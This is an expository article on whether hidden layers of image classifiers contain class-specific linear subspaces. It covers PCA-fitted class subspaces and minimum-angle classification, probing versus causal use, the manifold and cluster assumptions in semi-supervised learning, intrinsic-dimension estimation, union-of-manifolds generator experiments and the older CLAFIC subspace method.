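# Class-Specific Subspaces in Deep Network Hidden Layers: Binary Detection, Manifolds and Clusters

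## What a class subspace is and what would make it a detector

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are chains of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The layers between the picture and the answer are called hidden layers. The lists that a hidden layer produces for pictures of a single class, say all the 3s, may occupy only a small part of the space of possible lists. If so, that part might work by itself as a detector of 3s, answering yes or no without the rest of the classifier. But "part" and "detector" can each mean several things, and a result that holds for one meaning can fail for another.

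### One small network

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, which gives the network 784 input numbers. The network has four hidden layers, with 128, 512, 2048 and 2048 units, and ten output scores, one per digit. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of every number in the previous layer, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights and constants, which number about 5.4 million. After training on correctly labelled digits, the network classified 97.87% of unseen test images correctly.

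When the network processes an image of a 3, the second hidden layer outputs 512 numbers, which form the image's *activation vector* h at that layer. All the activation vectors the layer could produce make up its *hidden space*, which many papers call latent space, with one axis per unit. Each of the 60,000 training images becomes a point in this space, and roughly 6,000 of them are 3s. No point has a negative coordinate, because the units never output negative numbers.

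### Fitting a subspace to one class

A *linear subspace* is the set of all vectors one can build by scaling and adding a few fixed vectors. A line through the origin is a subspace of one dimension, a plane through the origin a subspace of two. Take r perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace, and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix U. The *projection* of h onto the subspace is then

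Ph, where P = UUᵀ

Multiplying h by Uᵀ gives its r coordinates within the subspace, and multiplying those by U turns them back into a vector of the full hidden space. The result is the point of the subspace closest to h. The angle θ between h and its projection measures how well h fits:

cos θ = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. An angle of zero means h lies in the subspace, and 90 degrees means it has no component there. Doubling h doubles both lengths and does not change θ, so the angle depends on the pattern of activations across the units, not on their overall strength.

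Suppose that in a toy layer with three units, class A occupies the line through (1, 1, 0) and class B the line through (0, 1, 1). The projection of h = (2, 1, 0) is (1.5, 1.5, 0) onto A's line and (0, 0.5, 0.5) onto B's. The angle between h and A's line is about 18 degrees, compared with about 72 degrees for B's, so h more closely resembles class A.

In a real network nobody knows the subspace in advance, and the usual way to fit one is *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that takes up most of the remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the cloud's covariance matrix, and the eigenvalue λ of each one equals the variance along it. In a layer of d units, one keeps the smallest number r of directions for which

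(λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) ≥ 0.99

or whatever other share one has chosen.

Ordinary PCA measures variation around the mean of a class's activation vectors, so it gives a flat sheet through that mean rather than a subspace through the origin. To get a subspace through the origin, Ketha and Ramaswamy add the negative of every activation vector h to the set. The doubled set has mean zero, and its covariance matrix is the average of hhᵀ over the class. They fit one such *class subspace* per digit at every layer, keeping 99% of the variance.

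PCA on the 3s doesn't use the 8s, so it finds the directions in which the 3s vary, not what distinguishes them from the 8s. The subspaces of the two digits may share many directions. The dimension r is also partly a choice. When Ketha and Ramaswamy lowered the threshold to 75%, 50% or 25%, or kept a single component, the smaller subspaces often classified MNIST digits better than the 99% ones.

### Subspaces, neurons and regions

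A "part of the hidden space" can be a fitted subspace, but it can also be a *neuron subset*, which keeps some of the units and ignores the rest. A neuron subset is itself a subspace aligned with the axes, and its P is a diagonal matrix with a one for every unit kept and a zero for every unit dropped. A fitted subspace can have few dimensions and still involve many units. Class A's line in the toy example has one dimension but involves two units, and a single direction can mix all 512. Finding a low-dimensional subspace for the 3s is therefore no evidence that the network has neurons dedicated to 3s.

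The third candidate is a region, which may be curved and may have edges. A subspace is flat and extends forever. It also contains the negative of every vector in it, which the layer in the example could never produce. The activations of the 3s fill only a region inside the subspace, and if that region is curved, it can have fewer dimensions than the subspace. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but needs a two-dimensional plane to contain it. Ketha and Ramaswamy use subspaces despite this mismatch because fitting curved sets can take a lot of computation.

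Dikkala, Kaplun and Panigrahy (2021), in *For Manifold Learning, Deep Neural Networks can be Locality Sensitive Hash Functions*, describe what such a region might be in input space. In their model each class has its own manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface. One set of numbers determines which surface an image lies on (a canonical dog, say), and another moves the image along it by changing pose, background or lighting. Some questions make sense for regions but not for subspaces. *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks* (2023) examines whether a path, straight or bent, can join two points of a class without leaving the class, both among the inputs and in the hidden layers.

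Two assumptions about data motivate the search for such regions. The *manifold assumption* is that high-dimensional data lie on or near a set of much lower dimension. *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (2026) describes a version for classification, in which each class gathers on its own sub-manifold. The *cluster assumption* is that points in the same cluster tend to share a class, so that class boundaries run through regions with little data. Both assumptions concern the data, so it takes a further argument to conclude that a trained network has class subspaces in its hidden layers.

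### Which question the detector answers

Ketha and Ramaswamy's Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier measures the angle between a vector and each of the ten class subspaces, then picks the digit with the smallest angle. It always picks a class, even when the vector fits none of them. In the toy layer, for example, it returns A for h = (1.2, 0, 1), which lies about 57 degrees from A's line and 63 degrees from B's.

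A *one-versus-rest classifier* makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a digit is a 3 or one of the other nine. Its designer still has examples of the other nine and can use them to place the boundary. *Improving Fine-Tuning with Latent Cluster Correction* (2025) describes an earlier design that uses a separate network for each class and runs them all in parallel.

A *one-class detector* is built using only examples of 3s. It might accept any image whose activation vector lies within a threshold angle of the 3s' subspace, with the threshold set from the 3s alone. It has to reject other digits, letters and shoes without using examples of them.

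These decisions can give very different results. Suppose that 3s lie up to 25 degrees from their own subspace, and that 8s lie 20 degrees from the 3s' subspace but only 10 from their own. Picking the smallest angle classifies every 8 correctly, but a detector that accepts everything within 25 degrees of the 3s' subspace mistakes every 8 for a 3. The ten-way choice succeeds because it also uses the angles to the other subspaces, so a high score on it would not reveal the detector's errors.

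### Decodable, sufficient, used

Even with the part of the hidden space and the decision specified, one might make three different claims about a class and that part.

The class is *decodable* from part of a layer if a simple rule applied to the activations there predicts the class better than guessing. The part is *sufficient* if using it alone predicts the class as well as using the whole layer. For a one-class detector, this must hold without the other classes' subspaces too. The network *uses* the part if changing the activations there changes the network's prediction.

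In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) offer a way to measure sufficiency relative to the rest of the layer. They train one classifier on the projection Ph and call its accuracy *retention*. They train another on what remains, (I − P)h, where I is the identity matrix, and call its accuracy *leakage*. A subspace is sufficient in this sense if its retention matches the accuracy on the full layer.

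A subspace that is enough to detect a class, such as the 3s, need not be the only one. In BERT, a language model, Naowarat and colleagues fitted subspaces for the gender of the person in a short biography by two methods, logistic regression and LEACE, a technique for erasing a concept from a representation. Both subspaces retained as much information about gender as the full vector. Gender was still easy to read from the remainder after the logistic-regression subspace was removed, but it almost vanished after the LEACE subspace was removed. So at least two different subspaces were sufficient. Their subspaces separate the values of a concept, whereas a class subspace in the PCA sense fits one class, but in both cases one can measure how much information the subspace retains and how much is left after removing it.

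### What a probe can settle

Most of the evidence comes from *probes*, simple classifiers that a researcher trains or fits on a layer's activations to test what can be read from them. The name goes back, for image networks, to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Their probe is the simplest classifier in common use,

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

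where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. The researcher trains W and b on the class labels and prevents that training from affecting the network. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers, with hardly a step backwards. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces similar experiments on language representations back to 2015. The smallest-angle rule is a probe as well, one that takes its parameters straight from PCA.

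Deeper layers are more readable, even though no layer can add information about the class that its input lacked. Alain and Bengio explain this by distinguishing readability from information. A photograph of a lion and a printout of the same file as raw code may contain the same information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. A probe measures whether the class is present in a form that a simple rule can pick up.

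A good score establishes little beyond that, and does not even show that the network learned anything. In Alain and Bengio's MNIST example, the random layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A large probe may also learn the task by itself, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe and not the layer. One control that Belinkov reviews is to train the same probe on randomised labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels.

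A probe on all 512 units doesn't show whether a smaller part of the layer is sufficient. Testing that requires comparing a probe restricted to that part with the full-layer probe. The softmax probe also chooses among known classes, so its success is no better evidence that a one-class detector would work than the smallest-angle rule's success is.

A probe cannot show whether a network uses a property, because the probe's score does not depend on anything the network does after the layer being probed. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states formally that a readout can recover a property perfectly from a layer while interventions on that property leave the network's prediction unchanged. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count between one and ten black shapes. This type of network splits an image into patches and keeps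 one vector for each patch, plus an extra vector that gathers the answer. To test for use, they copied a patch's vector from a run on one image into a run on another, then let the second run finish. In the final layers, a linear probe read the count from the shapes' patches with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those vectors did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying one shape's vector from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The experiment covers only one network and synthetic images, but it is enough to show that a high probe score does not establish use and a low score does not rule it out.

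Ketha and Ramaswamy retrained the MNIST network on labels they had scrambled until about 72% were wrong. It then scored about 34% on correctly labelled test images, while class subspaces fitted in its later layers with the same wrong labels scored over 80%. At this level of scrambling, subspaces from an untrained network did at least as well, so training may only have preserved class information that random layers already make readable. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the network learned to distinguish the digits but failed to use that information in its answers. It also doesn't show where information was lost. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes a model that always answers "class zero" while another of its output scores determines the right class exactly. A probe would beat that model's answers even though the information had reached the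 output.

The direct test of whether the network uses the part of h inside the subspace is to delete it, replacing h with (I − P)h, and run the remaining layers. Elazar and colleagues did this to language models in 2021, removing properties such as parts of speech, and Belinkov reports that high probe accuracy did not reliably go with a large drop in performance. Earlier, in 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues had more favourable results when they shifted activations along a probe's gradient, which improved a language model's performance on tests of subject-verb agreement. So networks use only some of the properties that a probe can decode. For a PCA class subspace, the deletion test also needs a control. A subspace that holds 99% of the variance of the 3s, measured from the origin, holds 99% of their average squared length, so deleting it leaves almost nothing of a typical 3's activation vector.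 The network would probably then fail on the 3s even if the subspace were not specific to them. To check, one would have to delete another digit's subspace of the same size and compare the results.

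## The manifold and cluster assumptions as claims about data

The usual wording of the manifold and cluster assumptions comes from *semi-supervised learning*, which trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, such as 100 labelled images of digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. The unlabelled images show which images are common, but not what any of them depicts. They can improve a classifier only if the distribution of the images, p(x), carries information about the label of a given image, p(y|x). The cluster assumption is a guess about what that information is, whereas the manifold assumption, taken literally, concerns only p(x).

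### What each assumption lets unlabelled data do

*Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning*, the opening chapter of a book edited by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), begins with the *smoothness assumption* that nearby points have similar outputs. All learning from examples needs this assumption. Without it, a labelled 3 would be no guide to the label of an almost identical image. In the semi-supervised version, two points that are close together in a high-density region should have similar outputs. Applied over many small steps, this can link points that are far apart. If a chain of common images leads from one 3 to a very different-looking 3, both should have the same label. Points separated by a low-density region can have different labels.

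Because the cluster assumption links clusters to classes, one can cluster all the images and then use the few labelled ones to assign a class to each cluster. A class may still consist of several clusters, such as 7s with a crossbar and 7s without.

*Low-density separation* applies the same idea to class boundaries. A boundary through a dense region would split a cluster between two classes. The chapter's example is the boundary between 0s and 1s. An image exactly on it would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

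The two wordings are equivalent but suggest different algorithms. The boundary version leads to the *transductive support vector machine*. An ordinary support vector machine places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest labelled points on either side, and the transductive kind also keeps the boundary away from unlabelled points. One way to train it is to fit a boundary to the labelled points, use it to label the rest, refit it to all the points and repeat. Chapelle and Zien worked on methods of this family, which penalise boundaries that cut through clusters, in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation* (2005).

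The manifold assumption is attractive because the number of examples a learner needs can grow exponentially with the dimension. A grid with ten steps per axis has 100 cells in two dimensions and 10⁷⁸⁴ in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. Distances also become less informative in high dimensions, because all pairs of points tend to be about equally far apart. If the data lie close to a low-dimensional manifold, a learner can in effect work in the manifold's own dimension. Unlabelled points help show the manifold's shape, so an algorithm can measure distances along it. On a rolled-up sheet of paper, two points on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. Predicting labels still requires the assumption that they change slowly along the manifold.

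### When unlabelled data help

Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, turned the cluster assumption into a mathematical condition. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x belongs to class 1 rather than class 0. The best possible classifier predicts class 1 wherever η(x) is at least 1/2. Rigollet requires this classifier to predict the same class throughout each cluster. Labels inside a cluster may still be noisy, as long as the same class is more likely everywhere in it.

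Suppose we already know the clusters T₁, T₂, and so on. A natural method is to take a majority vote of the labelled points in each one. Rigollet proves that, inside the clusters, the expected error of this method exceeds that of the best classifier by at most

2 Σⱼ δⱼ exp(−nδⱼ²/2), where δⱼ = ∫ |2η(x) − 1| dP(x), taken over Tⱼ

Here n is the number of labelled points and P is the distribution of the inputs. A cluster has a large δⱼ if it holds much of the data and one class clearly predominates in it. For example, take two clusters that each hold half the data, with a 90% chance of the majority class at every point. Then |2η(x) − 1| is 0.8, each δⱼ is 0.4, and the bound is 1.6 exp(−0.08n), which is about 0.03 with 50 labels and 0.0005 with 100. Even the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time because of the noise, so almost all the remaining error is unavoidable. In ordinary supervised learning,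 the excess error typically shrinks only like 1/√n, or roughly like 1/n when the labels have little noise. Mey and Loog, in a survey of the field, call the cluster assumption very strong because it enables exponentially fast learning.

Rigollet defines clusters as connected parts of the region where the density of the data exceeds a threshold, and he treats parts as one cluster if the gap between them is too small. The statistician chooses the threshold and the smallest gap that counts, so whether a dataset satisfies the assumption can depend on these choices. The exponential rate applies only to points inside the clusters. The assumption does not constrain labels outside them, and Rigollet proves that unlabelled data cannot improve the worst-case rate there.

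Unlabelled data can even make a classifier less accurate, according to the opening chapter of the 2006 book. One early method fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, using labelled and unlabelled points together. If the classes do not have that shape, the unlabelled points can skew the fit.

Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, analysed the question in terms of the size of the gap between clusters. For any fixed gap, enough labelled data make unlabelled data unnecessary. But for any fixed number of labels, some problems have a gap so small that supervised learning fails, even though someone who knew the clusters would make few errors. To illustrate roughly, if n points fill a d-dimensional unit cube, neighbours lie about n^(−1/d) apart. In two dimensions, 100 labelled points are about 0.1 apart and 10,000 unlabelled points about 0.01 apart, so a gap of 0.05 is visible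 only in the unlabelled data.

By the same calculation, even 60,000 points in 784 dimensions would be about 0.99 apart, so hardly any gap would be visible. If the points filled a ten-dimensional set of the same width, they would be about 0.33 apart. The two assumptions are therefore connected, because clusters are easier to find when the data also have a low dimension.

However, unlabelled data may help little if low dimension is the only assumption. In *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Regression*, Lafferty and Wasserman study predicting a number rather than a class, and note that similar results hold for classification. When the function to be learned has smooth second derivatives and the data fill D dimensions, the best achievable squared error with n labels shrinks like n^(−4/(4+D)). Halving the error then takes 2^((4+D)/4) times as many labels, or 2¹⁹⁷ times as many for D = 784.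 If the data lie on a manifold of dimension 12, it takes 16 times as many.

Lafferty and Wasserman prove that an ordinary regression method can reach the faster rate from labelled data alone. The method predicts from nearby labelled points, with the neighbourhood size chosen using held-out labels, and does not require knowledge of the manifold or even its dimension. They also examine a popular way of using unlabelled points, which connects neighbouring points in a graph and penalises differences between their predictions, and find that it does not improve the rate.

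Niyogi (2013), in *Manifold Regularization and Semi-supervised Learning*, responds with a class of problems where this kind of penalty does help and purely supervised learners fail. The results are compatible, because a rate describes a single problem as the number of labels grows, while for any given number of labels, a sufficiently complicated manifold can make supervised learners fail. But together they make semi-supervised learning a poor test of the manifold assumption, since data can lie exactly on a manifold without the unlabelled examples helping.

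### Neither assumption implies the other

Data can satisfy the manifold assumption exactly and still fail the cluster assumption. Suppose the data lie along a line segment whose left half is class A and whose right half is class B. The segment is a one-dimensional manifold, but it forms a single cluster containing both classes, and any boundary between them has to pass through a region with plenty of data. The same problem arises when A and B are two segments that cross to form an X. Each class separately is a manifold, although the X is not one at the crossing point, and any boundary between the classes has to pass through that point, where there is also plenty of data.

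Suppose the points of two classes are spread evenly through two solid balls in 784 dimensions, one class per ball, each ball with radius 1 and their centres 3 apart. An empty gap of width 1 separates the balls, so the cluster assumption holds, but the manifold assumption fails because describing a point in either ball takes all 784 coordinates.

Together, the two assumptions do not imply that a class is linear. Suppose class A is a circle of radius 1 around the origin and class B a circle of radius 2. Each class is one-dimensional, and there is a clear gap between them. But no straight line separates them, and the subspaces that PCA would fit cannot tell the classes apart. A circle varies equally in both directions of the plane, so PCA must keep both directions to retain 99% of the variance. Each class's subspace is then the whole plane, and every point makes an angle of zero with it. Linearity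 does not imply clusters either, since any two subspaces meet at the origin. Evidence that a class has its own linear subspace in a hidden layer therefore supports a different claim from these two assumptions.

### Estimating the dimension of data

Any finite set of images, including all 60,000 digits, lies exactly on some smooth curve, so the manifold assumption is testable only with limits on the manifold's dimension, its size and how sharply it bends. The test is then whether some manifold within those limits passes close enough to the data on average. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan posed the problem in this form in 2016.

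Most empirical work asks the narrower question of how many dimensions the data seem to have locally. If points fill a d-dimensional set evenly, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows like r^d. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a curve, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. Let T_j(x) be the distance from the point x to its jth nearest neighbour. The usual estimator, which Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, trace to Levina and Bickel in 2004, is

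d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(T_k(x) / T_j(x)) ]⁻¹

with the sum running from j = 1 to k − 1. In an evenly filled d-dimensional set, the average logarithm is expected to be 1/d, which is why the formula inverts it.

Suppose the four nearest neighbours of x are at distances 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.4. The logarithms of 2.4/1, 2.4/1.5 and 2.4/2 are 0.88, 0.47 and 0.18. Their average is 0.51, and the estimated dimension is the inverse of that, about 2. If the distances were 1, 1.07, 1.12 and 1.16, the estimate would be about 11. In high dimensions, the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance, so small errors in those distances change the estimate considerably. For a whole dataset, one usually averages the logarithms over all the points and then inverts the average. TwoNN is a popular special case that uses only two neighbours.

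Schulte and Rügamer tested the estimator on datasets of known dimension and found that it tends to underestimate high dimensions, by an amount that grows drastically as the dimension rises. They also argue that changes in the estimate across a network's layers do not track changes in the true dimension. For raw images, an estimate far below the number of pixels still suggests that the pixels do not vary freely, but its exact value is not very reliable. A low estimate also does not establish that the data form a smooth surface, or that they form one piece rather than many.

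### One manifold or many

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, propose that images lie on a *union of manifolds*, several disjoint pieces whose dimensions may differ. They argue that a single manifold is the wrong model because it has the same dimension everywhere, while describing an 8 probably takes more numbers than describing a 1. They also suggest that the pieces roughly match the classes. They reason that one can gradually deform any 2 into any other 2 while keeping it a 2, but that deforming a 2 into an 8 would pass through images that are neither.

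If they are right, image data satisfy a strong form of both assumptions. Each class would be low-dimensional, and the gaps between classes would be empty rather than just sparse.

Brown and colleagues test for gaps with image generators. The kind they use draws random noise z and turns it into an image G(z) with a neural network. The network is a continuous function, so a small change in z never makes the image jump. The noise comes from a distribution without gaps, usually a Gaussian. Brown and colleagues prove that the resulting images cannot have gaps either, because a continuous function maps a connected set to a connected set. If some values of z produce 2s and others produce 8s, z can be changed gradually from one to the other, and G must produce a continuous series of images along the way.

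One generator therefore cannot exactly match data that lies in separate pieces, but a collection of generators can. Brown and colleagues trained one generator on each class, then produced each new image by picking a class with probability proportional to its size and running that class's generator. Because each generator was trained only on its own class, training all of them took no more computation than training one generator on everything, though the collection has more parameters in total. As a control, they trained another collection of generators on random groups of images.

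They used two main types of generator, Wasserstein autoencoders (WAEs) and variational autoencoders (VAEs). Both learn to compress an image into a short code and to reconstruct the image from that code with a decoder. Both generate new images by feeding random codes to the decoder. The score is the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares generated images with real ones using the features of a pretrained image network. A lower score is better. The datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes). Each figure below is a mean over three runs, and the ranges are standard errors, which were 2.0 or less for the VAEs.

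| Dataset | WAE, one generator | WAE, random groups | WAE, classes | VAE, one generator | VAE, random groups | VAE, classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 ± 2.1 | 23.7 ± 2.8 | 13.5 ± 0.2 | 110.7 | 155.4 | 81.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 ± 2.4 | 61.1 ± 3.6 | 36.8 ± 1.4 | 100.1 | 125.6 | 87.7 |
| SVHN | 89.8 ± 12.2 | 77.6 ± 1.7 | 83.7 ± 15.2 | 93.2 | 115.6 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 ± 1.2 | 154.7 ± 0.5 | 133.3 ± 0.5 | 213.8 | 232.3 | 202.4 |
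| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 ± 0.7 | 146.5 ± 3.2 | 209.9 ± 3.5 | 198.4 | 220.9 | 203.3 |

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, splitting by class improved both types of generator while splitting at random made both worse, so extra parameters alone do not explain the improvement. On SVHN, the VAE results also favour splitting by class, but the WAE results are too noisy to support a conclusion, and the random groups had the best average.

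On CIFAR-100, however, splitting by class raised the WAE's FID from 145.0 to 209.9 and made the VAE slightly worse. Brown and colleagues suggest that each class has too few training images, only 500. But the WAEs trained on random groups did about as well as the single generator, which counts against this explanation if those groups were equally small. Two other results fit the explanation better. Splitting the data into ten larger groups, which a clustering algorithm found without using the labels, lowered the WAE's FID to 134.3. And splitting by class improved the FID of a two-stage generator, which compresses the images and then fits a second model to the codes, from 204.0 to 189.5.

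Brown and colleagues' own figures contradict their further argument that *conditional* WAEs beat ordinary WAEs on CIFAR-100. A conditional WAE is a single generator that receives the class label as an extra input. Their table gives it 206.0 ± 36.2, which is worse on average than the ordinary WAE's 145.0. The conditional VAE was also slightly worse than the ordinary VAE, at 203.0 compared with 198.4.

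### From better generators to disconnected data

Brown and colleagues call disconnected data the simplest explanation for any improvement from splitting by class, but the improvement could also arise because images of one class resemble each other more than images in general do. A generator trained only on 3s has less variety to learn than one trained on all digits, while a generator trained on a random tenth of MNIST has to learn the same variety as the full dataset from a tenth of the examples. The random-label control rules out the number of parameters as the explanation, but not this difference in variety.

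Photographs of one object turning smoothly through 180 degrees form a single connected curve. Ten generators, each trained on one of ten consecutive pieces of this curve, might well do better than one generator trained on the whole curve, and better than ten trained on random selections of the images, even though the data have no gaps. Brown and colleagues did not run a control that splits data known to be connected into groups of similar images. Their clustering results do not substitute for this control, because the algorithm they used returns ten groups whether or not the data have ten separate parts.

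Another of their baselines shows how much FID can change for reasons unrelated to gaps. They trained a WAE whose noise came from a mixture of ten Gaussians instead of a single Gaussian. They prove that neither version can produce a disconnected set of images, because even a mixture of Gaussians has no true gaps. On MNIST, the FID was 152.7 with ten Gaussians and 19.1 with one. By comparison, splitting MNIST by class improved FID by at most about 45 points, in the two-stage model.

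The proof concerns which images a generator can produce, not how often it produces them. Suppose the noise z is uniform between 0 and 1, and G(z) is 0 up to z = 0.4995, rises steeply to 1 at z = 0.5005, and stays at 1 after that. This function is continuous and its outputs form a connected set, but only 0.1% of them lie strictly between 0 and 1. So few intermediate images would barely affect a score based on a sample. A single generator can therefore in principle come very close to disconnected data, and when it doesn't, the cause is partly its training.

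The experiments therefore suggest that classes are useful groups for a generator to model separately on several image datasets, but they don't establish that the regions between classes are empty. We would expect the same results if the data were sparse between classes, as the cluster assumption requires, or if each class were merely less varied than the whole dataset. Brown and colleagues allow that some classes may touch, such as the 1s and 7s of MNIST.

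The evidence that classes differ in dimension is more direct. Brown and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour estimator to each class separately, in the five datasets above and in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN, and changing the number of neighbours made little difference. To see whether chance could explain the variation, they repeated the estimates on random subsets of 1,000 images from each class (300 for CIFAR-100). The estimates varied much less between subsets of one class than between classes, again except in SVHN.

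This check rules out chance but not bias, and a later experiment in the same work shows how large the bias can be. Brown and colleagues used an existing generator to make pictures of golden retrievers from 120 noise coordinates, so the true dimension of the pictures was at most 120. The estimator returned 22. When they set all but one of the coordinates to zero, the true dimension was at most 1 and the estimator returned 3. It returned 5 for the two sets combined, because averaging the logarithms gives more weight to the lower dimension. A single estimate for a mixed dataset can therefore be far from the dimension of most of its parts. The estimator did rank the two sets correctly, which is enough to support a claim that their dimensions differ, but the real classes differ far less than these two sets.

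The differences also had only small practical effects. On CIFAR-100, classes with higher estimated dimensions were harder to classify, but the correlation between dimension and accuracy was between −0.24 and −0.27 for three networks, so dimension accounted for at most about 7% of the variation. Giving those classes more weight in training raised accuracy from 61.38% to 61.77%. In the two-stage generators, matching the length of the code to each class's estimated dimension did not significantly improve on using the same length for every class. Matching the lengths did help with the golden retrievers, where the dimensions differed much more.

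In more recent work, Schulte and Rügamer describe the validity of the manifold hypothesis as still debated, and cite Brown and colleagues as the empirical evidence for the union version. *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* assumes a union of smooth low-dimensional pieces as its model of how networks represent data, so its theorems are not independent evidence that images have this structure.

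The layers of the MNIST classifier are continuous too, so if all the images form a connected set, their activation vectors at every hidden layer do as well. A completely empty gap between the 3s and the 8s in a hidden layer would therefore imply a gap between them in the images. But we cannot tell from a finite sample whether a gap is empty or a few rare inputs would fall in it. A layer that acts like the steep function above would turn evenly spread inputs into two tight groups with almost nothing in between. Clusters in a hidden layer can therefore come from the network, even when the images have no clusters.

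## Classifying by the nearest class subspace

Researchers represented each class by its own linear subspace decades before deep learning, at first in raw pixel space. In *Subspace Methods*, Fukui (2020) credits the method to Watanabe and Iijima, who developed it independently around 1970. Watanabe called his version CLAFIC, short for class-featuring information compression. Japanese industry later used extended versions successfully to read handwritten Chinese characters.

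### Subspace methods before deep learning

CLAFIC, as described in *Two-dimensional subspace classifiers for face recognition* (Cevikalp, Yavuz and colleagues, 2009), turns each image into a vector x of its pixel values. For each class, it averages the matrix xxᵀ over that class's training images, without first subtracting the class mean. It then takes the eigenvectors of this average in decreasing order of eigenvalue until their eigenvalues add up to a chosen share of the total, typically between 90% and 100%. These eigenvectors span the class's subspace. CLAFIC assigns a new image to the class whose subspace gives it the longest projection.

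The vector x, its projection Px and the remainder x − Px form a right-angled triangle, so

‖x‖² = ‖Px‖² + ‖x − Px‖²

The length of x is the same for every class, so the class with the longest projection also has the shortest remainder and the smallest angle. Choosing the nearest subspace is therefore the same as choosing the smallest angle, as long as every subspace passes through the origin.

A variant of CLAFIC subtracts each class's mean and measures the distance from x to a flat sheet through that mean. Wang (2015), in *Consistency Analysis of Nearest Subspace Classifier*, argues that with enough training data this variant's error approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve. The assumptions are strict: all classes are equally common, all the sheets have the same dimension, and each class's density falls off exponentially with the squared distance from its sheet. The proof also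 treats the density as depending only on that distance, so it doesn't cover two classes that occupy separate stretches of the same line. An ideal classifier could tell those classes apart, but the nearest-subspace rule could not.

CLAFIC's main weakness is that it fits each subspace without using the other classes. Fukui, citing Oja's 1983 book *Subspace Methods of Pattern Recognition*, says this is why the basic method wasn't accurate enough for many practical uses. The method assumes that the most prominent features of a class also distinguish it from other classes, which Cevikalp and colleagues consider seldom true. The subspaces of different classes also overlap if they have too many dimensions, and describe their own classes badly if they have too few.

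Learning subspace methods adjust the class subspaces to correct classification errors. One version classifies all the training images in each round. If it classifies a 3 as an 8, it adds a multiple of that image's xxᵀ to the matrix for the 3s, subtracts a multiple from the matrix for the 8s, and recomputes the eigenvectors. This rotates the 3s' subspace towards the image and the 8s' subspace away from it.

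A neural network can instead move the data so that the subspaces lie further apart. *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification* (2015) relates the accuracy of the nearest-subspace rule to the angles between the subspaces. *Learning optimally separated class-specific subspace representations using convolutional autoencoder* (2021) fits a seven-dimensional subspace to the photographs of each object in a collection and measures the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in another. For one pair of objects, this angle was 10 degrees in pixel space and 53 degrees in the space of a trained encoder network. For another pair, it rose only from 16 to 24 degrees.

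*Efficient Maximal Coding Rate Reduction by Variational Forms* (2022) uses a training objective whose best solutions place the classes in perpendicular subspaces. It gives each of the k classes about 1/k of the layer's dimensions, then assigns each input to the class whose subspace leaves the shortest remainder. Most classifiers train only to predict labels, so experiments are needed to determine whether their hidden layers also contain useful class subspaces.

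### The smallest angle in a hidden layer

The Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier (MASC) uses the same decision rule as CLAFIC but applies it to a hidden layer instead of pixels, though Ketha and Ramaswamy describe it as a new type of probe. The two methods also fit their subspaces in equivalent ways. MASC adds the negative of every activation vector before PCA, which has the same effect as not subtracting the class mean, as in CLAFIC.

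MASC's 99% threshold is therefore a share of the squared length measured from the origin. Suppose the class mean accounts for 90% of the average squared length and variation around the mean accounts for the other 10%. A single component close to the mean direction then covers about 90%, and the subspace can reach 99% while leaving out about a tenth of the variation.

For example, suppose a layer has three units, and class A's subspace spans the first two axes while class B's spans the third. A new image produces h = (3, 0, 4), which has length 5. Its projection onto A's plane is (3, 0, 0), so cos θ is 3/5 and the angle is 53.1 degrees. Its projection onto B's axis is (0, 0, 4), so cos θ is 4/5 and the angle is 36.9 degrees. MASC predicts B because the angle to B's subspace is smaller.

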